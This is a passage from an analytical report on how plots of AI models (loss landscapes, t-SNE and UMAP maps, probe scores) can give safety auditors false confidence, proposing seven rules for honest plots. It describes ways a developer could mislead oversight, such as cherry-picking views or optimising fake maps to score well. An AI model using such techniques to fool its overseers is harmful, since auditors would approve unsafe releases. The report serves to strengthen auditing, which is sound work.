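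The result is also less certain than the published p-values suggest. Kaufman and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for both perceived bias and trust. But only about 75 people saw each version, and a standard test using one total score per person would give p-values of about 0.1 for perceived bias and 0.2 for trust. The published analysis probably treated several answers from the same person as independent, which overstates the evidence. The fairer model's effect on trust is large enough to remain significant using one score per person (p ≈ 0.007).

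Among the 438 people who saw one of six existing chart designs, the correlation between how well they thought they understood the model and how well they actually did was only 0.33. Someone who feels that a chart has made a model clear may therefore still misunderstand it.

Participants also trusted the model much more when they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them one (d = 1.26). Personal interest may similarly tempt a manager who hopes to release a model to trust it, though a manager's position is very different from a loan applicant's.

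### What is known about overseers

None of these studies tested whether people misjudge an AI model after seeing a loss plot, an embedding map or a histogram of probe scores. The claim that such plots give overseers false confidence is an inference from how analysts choose and read plots, and from technical cases in which a reassuring picture was wrong.

The closest evidence comes from people whose jobs are somewhat similar to an auditor's. Peer reviewers accepted all 136 papers on visual analytics despite many mismatches between method and task. Reviewers are expected to check work much as auditors are, although the literature review does not show how many other papers they rejected or corrected. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners misunderstood visual explanations of models, trusted them too much and dismissed suspicious results. Bolukbasi's annotators saw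 patterns in random directions as readily as in neurons. They were judging part of a language model, but they read sentences rather than plots and did not have to decide whether the model was safe.

Overseers could do better than the participants in these studies, because an auditor may distrust a developer's evidence from the start and can demand further tests before approving a release. But an overseer may also know less about the methods than the researchers Jeon and colleagues interviewed, and the developer who chooses the plot has more to gain from a favourable reading. The existing studies do not show which of these influences is stronger.

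Researchers have given little attention to how people choose and read these plots. A 2025 survey by Jeon and colleagues found that research focuses more on inventing new methods than on how to interpret or evaluate them.

An experiment could test whether these plots give auditors false confidence. Researchers could prepare pairs of models, one safe and one with a hidden fault, whose plots look equally reassuring. All auditors would receive the same written test results for a given model, but only some would also see its plot. Each auditor would then judge whether the model was safe and report how sure they were. If the auditors who saw the plots were more confident but no more accurate, the plots would have given them false confidence.

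## Standards for honest plots

Until someone runs such an experiment, auditors must decide for themselves which plots to accept as evidence. The seven rules in this table are a proposal, not an established standard, and nobody has tested them as a set. Each rule addresses a known failure, and some published work already follows it.

| Rule | Failure it answers | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim, and whether it concerns some, most or all directions | People take a flat random slice as proof that a model is safe | Chen and colleagues plot "most-case" and "worst-case" directions separately |
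| 2. Say how you chose the view and how many you tried | An analyst tries many settings and shows only the clearest map | Farquhar and colleagues report on 50 runs of the same probe search |
| 3. Show the same plot for null data | Noise produces curves that look like stages of training | Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compare training paths with random walks |
| 4. Report what the view lost | Points that are far apart land on the same spot | Lause and colleagues measure how many true neighbours each map keeps |
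| 5. Repeat the plot with other seeds and settings, and show the spread | Clusters change from run to run | Nylund and colleagues make up to 1,000 maps of the same data |
| 6. Put a searched direction beside the random ones | Random planes miss a saddle or a steep direction | Böttcher and Wheeler plot the extreme directions of the Hessian |
| 7. Confirm the finding in the full space, or by intervention, on new data | Two groups separate only in the sample that produced the direction | Marks and Tegmark test their directions on new topics and use them to change a model's answers |

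The rules are meant for plots that support a decision. *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression* (Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues, 2003) divides data analysis into an exploratory phase, in which people form hypotheses, and a confirmatory phase, in which they test them. A researcher looking for ideas can ignore most of the rules. A plot in a safety case belongs to the confirmatory phase, even if its maker drew it while exploring the data.

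### What a hundred clean planes can show

The number and kind of views a developer needs depend on the claim. For example, "rounding the weights does little harm" is a claim about most directions, so random planes can support it. The developer should fix the random seeds before looking at any plot and report every plane.

Call a plane bad if the rate of dangerous answers exceeds some agreed limit anywhere in the plotted range, and let p be the share of all random planes that are bad. The chance that m independent planes are all clean is (1 − p)^m. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 0.05:

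p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean random planes | Upper bound on the share of bad planes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single clean plane provides almost no evidence, even about random directions. With a hundred clean planes, up to 3 per cent of all planes could still be bad. That bound holds only if the developer reports every plane it drew, so it would not apply if the developer drew 130 and showed only the 100 cleanest.

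The bound gives no information about a direction reached through training or chosen by an attacker. Suppose retraining would break a model with n = 1 billion weights, and the damage is visible in a plane only if the plane contains at least 1 per cent of the squared length of the retraining direction. The share of random planes that do so is 0.99^((n−2)/2), or about 1 in 10^(2.2 million). The company could draw random planes for years, see no damage in any of them and report a correct bound on p, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether retraining breaks the model.

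### Null plots for a safety claim

The right null data depend on the plot. For a training path, they are a random walk; for a probe, the same data with shuffled labels; and for a cluster map, an unclustered cloud with the same number of points as the real data and a similar spread.

The best null comparison for a plot meant to show safety is a model known to be unsafe in the relevant way. LLaMA2-7B-chat would work for claims about retraining, because it has a flat safety basin but is easy to retrain. If a company's plot looks much like the one for LLaMA2-7B-chat, it cannot be evidence that the company's model is harder to retrain.

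When judging a plot by eye, the auditor can hide it among 19 null plots and ask a colleague who has seen none of them to pick the odd one out. A colleague who is only guessing will pick the real plot one time in 20. This test guards against the habit of finding a pattern in any plot, as Bolukbasi's annotators did with random directions.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

The information lost in a projection is easy to report. For PCA, it is the share of variance that the plotted components don't explain. Maps made with t-SNE or UMAP have no such figure, so the usual scores count errors among neighbours. Trustworthiness falls when neighbours on the map are not neighbours in the data, and continuity falls when the map separates points that are neighbours in the data.

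scikit-learn's *sklearn.manifold.trustworthiness*, the documentation of a widely used software library, defines the first score for n points and neighbourhoods of k points as

T(k) = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, r(i, j) − k).

The inner sum runs over the k nearest neighbours j of point i on the map, and r(i, j) is the rank of j among the neighbours of i in the full space. A false neighbour that is really the 500th nearest point therefore adds a much larger penalty than one that is really the 12th. Continuity uses the same formula with the map and the full space swapped.

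Suppose points A, B and C lie along a ruler at 0, 2 and 5 cm, and D is 10 cm above the 2.4 cm mark. Projecting the points onto the ruler puts D between B and C. With n = 4 and k = 1, the factor in front of the sums is 2/16, or 1/8.

| Point | Nearest on the map | Its true rank | Penalty for trustworthiness | True nearest | Its rank on the map | Penalty for continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
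| A | B | 1 | 0 | B | 1 | 0 |
| B | D | 3 | 2 | A | 2 | 1 |
| C | D | 3 | 2 | B | 2 | 1 |
| D | B | 1 | 0 | B | 1 | 0 |

Trustworthiness is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5 and continuity is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The map mostly keeps true neighbours close, but it makes an outlier look like an ordinary point.

Kaski and colleagues, who introduced trustworthiness, estimated that neighbourhoods chosen at random score about 0.5, so a score of 0.5 is poor. They also compared methods with random linear projections, as a rough guide to the worst result a real method would give. Any report of trustworthiness should include such a baseline.

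The factor in the formula is correct only when the neighbourhood size, k, is less than half the number of data points, n. *Multidimensional scaling informed by F-statistic* gives the same formula but uses it for neighbourhoods of about 75 per cent of the data as well as 8 per cent. At 75 per cent, 2n − 3k − 1 is negative, so errors would raise the score unless the software uses a different factor.

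Kaski and colleagues argue that trustworthiness matters more than continuity in a first look at the data. A false neighbour is visible and misleads the viewer, whereas a missing one only means the viewer may overlook a discovery. This makes sense for biologists looking for hypotheses. But an auditor looking for rare failures needs to avoid overlooking them, and should ask for both scores.

Neither score is sensitive to rare failures, because both are averages. If one dangerous conversation on a map of 10,000 lands in the middle of a harmless cluster and becomes a false neighbour of ten others, trustworthiness at k = 10 falls by at most about 0.0002. The penalties for individual points are more useful to an auditor than their average. Kaski and colleagues used them to remove the least trustworthy tenth of the genes from one of their maps, and suggested looking for the removed genes' neighbours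 directly in the data. Points removed this way would be a good place to start an audit.

### Many maps instead of one

Programs for t-SNE and UMAP make random choices, so they can produce different maps of the same data. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* compares repeated UMAP runs on 31 datasets, using the default settings. It rotates, shifts and rescales the maps to match a reference map, then measures the remaining differences. Some datasets gave nearly the same map every time, while others gave very different ones. On one artificial dataset of circles, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run.

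The median map places each point at its median position across the runs. On the circles, it showed the clusters that exist in the data. Across all the datasets, it was about as faithful as a single run by most measures, so its main benefit is that nobody has to choose one run over the others.

They tried five ways to show the spread:

- the median map, with colours for how far each point moves between runs
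- a row of maps, from the one closest to the reference to the one farthest from it
- an ellipse around each point's average position
- lines that trace each point from run to run
- a density map of all the runs together, with contours around the densest 50 and 95 per cent

The row of maps is probably the most useful to an auditor, because it shows whether a cluster splits or merges. The other displays show the movement of points better, but their ellipses and lines take practice to read. The team has not yet tested which display helps people most.

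Repeating a run does not reveal an error that every run shares, such as the false structure in UMAP's maps of a plain Gaussian cloud. To address this, the team added a little noise to the data before each run, or left out some of the points. Noise of 1 or 5 per cent reduced the false structure and had little effect on the quality scores. Larger disturbances tended to improve the overall layout but preserve close neighbours less well.

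These experiments varied the random seed and the data but not UMAP's settings, which an audit should vary as well. Jeon adds that current measures of instability record how much a map changes, not whether the change affects the reader's task. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether honest and deceptive answers form separate groups needs to know if the groups merge in one run out of five, but can mostly ignore changes in where they appear on the page.

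### The cost of searching

Adding a searched direction requires a worst-case search, which takes a lot of compute, but random plots do too. A plane with 21 by 21 points and 80 requests at each point requires 35,280 answers from the model, so a hundred planes require about 3.5 million. Peng and colleagues needed only 520 answers to test a model after fine-tuning it on harmful examples. For claims about retraining, this direct test takes much less compute than random plots, which can't show whether the claims are true.

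A more serious objection is that no search is complete. If a search finds no failure, the model may be safe or the search may be poor, as the early tests of adversarial logit pairing showed. The developer should therefore run the same search on a model that others have already broken. If it finds no failure there, its result is not evidence that the developer's model is safe. Searching only along Hessian directions is also not enough, because safety training can flatten even the steepest direction without making the model harder to retrain.

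Some direction will break almost any model, so finding one does not show that a model is fragile. The effort required to break the model can distinguish fragile models from sturdy ones. A model that fails after ten examples is more fragile than one that fails after ten thousand, so a developer should report that number and the methods tried.

The last rule is the most important, because a plot that breaks the other six may still represent the model accurately, and only a further test can show whether it does. An auditor with time for only one of the seven checks should choose this one. To confirm a gap on a t-SNE map, it can be enough to compare the average distances within and between the groups in the full space. Confirming a direction in activation space requires scoring new prompts and running an intervention.

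### One caption, before and after

Suppose the company that wants to publish its model's weights submits a loss plot. The loss is the share of 80 harmful requests that the model answers, and the surface is flat and close to zero. All names and numbers in the two captions are invented. The company's caption reads:

> Safety landscape of Model M. The rate of harmful answers stays near zero throughout the neighbourhood of the released weights. Model M's safety is robust to changes in its weights.

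Under the seven rules, the caption for the same picture would be:

> This plot shows how often Model M (7 billion weights) gives harmful answers after random changes to its weights. It supports a claim about most random changes, such as rounding errors, but not about retraining. We fixed 100 random planes in advance and tested 441 points in each, changing each layer's weights by up to 10 per cent of their length as a vector. We show the worst plane, where the rate of harmful answers reached 2.5 per cent. No plane exceeded our limit of 5 per cent, so we have 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 3 per cent of all such planes would exceed it. On average, a random plane captures less than a billionth of the squared length of any direction chosen beforehand. The right-hand panel shows Model N, which looks equally flat even though fine-tuning on ten harmful examples is known to break it. The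 rate for Model M rises to 91 per cent along the red line, which follows the direction in which fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples moved its weights. Five fine-tuning runs with different examples and seeds gave rates of 86 to 93 per cent on 520 new requests.

Both versions show the same surface, but an auditor who reads the second caption would not approve the release. The company would probably drop the plot and report the fine-tuning runs, which are the evidence the auditor needs.

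The second caption is also several times as long as the first, and a busy reader may skip most of it. The company could move the sampling details to an appendix, but the limits of the claim and the fine-tuning result should stay next to the picture.

If the rate had instead stayed below 5 per cent after fine-tuning on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 harmful examples, the company could say that Model M withstood that much retraining with the methods tested. That claim would be useful, although it still wouldn't cover all directions.

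### Scores that reward a bad map

Reporting what a map lost means reporting quality scores, and these have serious faults. One of the most common scores, normalised stress, compares each distance d in the data with the corresponding distance δ on the map:

√(Σ(d − δ)² / Σd²).

A perfect map drawn ten times too large has a stress of 9, which is worse than the stress of 1 for a map that puts every point on the same spot. Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025), in *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence*, found the same problem when they compared random layouts with layouts from MDS, a method designed to minimise stress. After they enlarged all the layouts tenfold, the random ones had lower stress in nearly 80 per cent of trials.

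The remedy is to multiply the map's distances by the factor α that minimizes stress, α = Σdδ/Σδ². (Smelser and colleagues print Σd² in the denominator, but setting the derivative to zero gives Σδ².) Scores corrected this way did not produce such reversals between MDS and random layouts.

Even with correct scaling, someone can optimise a map for its score. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025) did this deliberately in *Necessary but not Sufficient*. They trained one neural network to predict a quality score from the positions of the points, and a second to move the points to raise the predicted score. They then spread the points out to make the result look like an ordinary map. They ran 480 experiments on six datasets and measured 17 scores for each map.

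A fake map of the MNIST digits scored 0.910 on trustworthiness, while the genuine map, made with a standard method called Isomap, scored 0.763, even though the fake no longer showed any usable pattern. Another fake was shaped like a dumbbell, which corresponds to nothing in the data. It scored 0.425 on neighbourhood hit, the share of a point's neighbours on the map that have its label, while the genuine map scored 0.419. But the fakes did not always outscore the genuine maps. Turning a t-SNE map of the same digits into a false ring lowered neighbourhood hit from 0.855 to 0.474.

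Machado and colleagues conclude that low scores are a good reason to reject a map, but that scores alone can't justify accepting one. They think a misleading map with high scores is unlikely to arise by accident, but making one on purpose took them three to four minutes on an ordinary computer. A developer who tries hundreds of settings and keeps the map with the highest trustworthiness score is doing a milder version of the same search.

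Common scores hardly respond to some false patterns, so a misleading map can score well without being optimised to do so. In *Mind the Gaps*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) scattered 3,000 points evenly over a nearly flat square in three dimensions. The t-SNE map showed gaps that are not in the data, yet its trustworthiness was 0.9999. In another test, they mapped 3,250 points with two methods, one of which left holes known to be artefacts. The map with the holes had the lower, and so better, stress (0.256 against 0.271). Both maps had a trustworthiness of about 0.57, not much above the level for random neighbourhoods.

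*Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (Ros, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026), a later paper by the same team, proposes the Gap Index, a score for the empty space itself. A program divides the map into triangles with data points at their corners, then compares each triangle's share of the total area on the map with the share that the same three points have in the full space. The index is a weighted average of the differences, and 0 means no distortion. The team distorted a map of 5,000 points from a 200-dimensional ball until it showed obvious false gaps. Stress, trustworthiness and continuity hardly changed, but the Gap Index rose from 0.444 to 0.745. A program can also colour the triangles to show readers which gaps to distrust.

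The Gap Index has a weakness that matters for activations. When all distances in the data are nearly equal, all triangles in the full space have nearly the same area, so the index mostly measures how unevenly the points lie on the map.

Even a sound score can be hard to interpret. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) ask "what does a stress of 0.2 mean?" and whether the k in trustworthiness should match the perplexity of the t-SNE map. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* argues that most scores compare a map with the noisy data, so a map scores better if it reproduces the noise. It proposes comparing the map with the underlying signal instead, but nobody knows the signal exactly outside simulations.

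These faults make quality scores weak evidence for a map, but developers should still report the scores. Machado and colleagues found that maps optimised for neighbour scores tended to do worse on distance-based scores, so a developer should report at least one of each kind. A score is also easier to interpret next to the same score for null data. An auditor can reject a map that does badly on either kind of score, but should still seek confirmation of a map that does well on both.

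### Choosing by software or teaching readers

People kept misusing t-SNE and UMAP after well-known guides warned against it, so there is little reason to expect another list of rules to do better by itself. Jeon thinks written guides have had limited influence partly because reading them takes expertise and effort, and considers two other approaches.

One proposal is to let software choose the dimensionality reduction method. Jeon imagines a program called VoyagerDR that would take a description of the data and the question in ordinary language, then select a suitable method and its settings. This would help analysts who use UMAP because a colleague recommended it. But users might learn even less about the methods, and the best choice also depends on how they weigh accuracy, stability and speed.

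The other approach is to teach people in a more engaging way, with tutorials and interactive exercises. In one exercise, readers would use a t-SNE map to estimate how different two groups are, then see the true distances. As a middle option, Jeon suggests software that warns users about unsuitable settings or explains its recommendations. Jeon concludes that researchers should pursue all of these ideas at once.

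Software has the advantage of reaching many people. A library of quality scores from Jeon's group had been downloaded more than 20,000 times by December 2025, though downloads do not show whether anyone changed a plot because of it. Automatic selection has a weakness that more development may not fix, because a program has to choose by some score, and a misleading map can score highly. The program also cannot determine whether a plot will support a claim about rounding errors or one about attackers unless the developer supplies that information honestly.

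Automation is therefore better suited to keeping records than to making the final choice. A plotting program could log every view an analyst tried, run the null comparison, repeat the map with new seeds and print the results under the picture. An analyst who made 20 maps and showed only one would then have to make a deliberate effort to hide the other 19.

Teaching still matters for the people who judge the plots, though they may need less of it than analysts do. An auditor can ask which directions a claim covers, or demand a test on new data, without knowing how to tune t-SNE. Unlike the writers of earlier guides, auditors can also refuse a plot that lacks this information. It is unknown whether they would do so, and whether developers would then draw better plots or just write longer captions.
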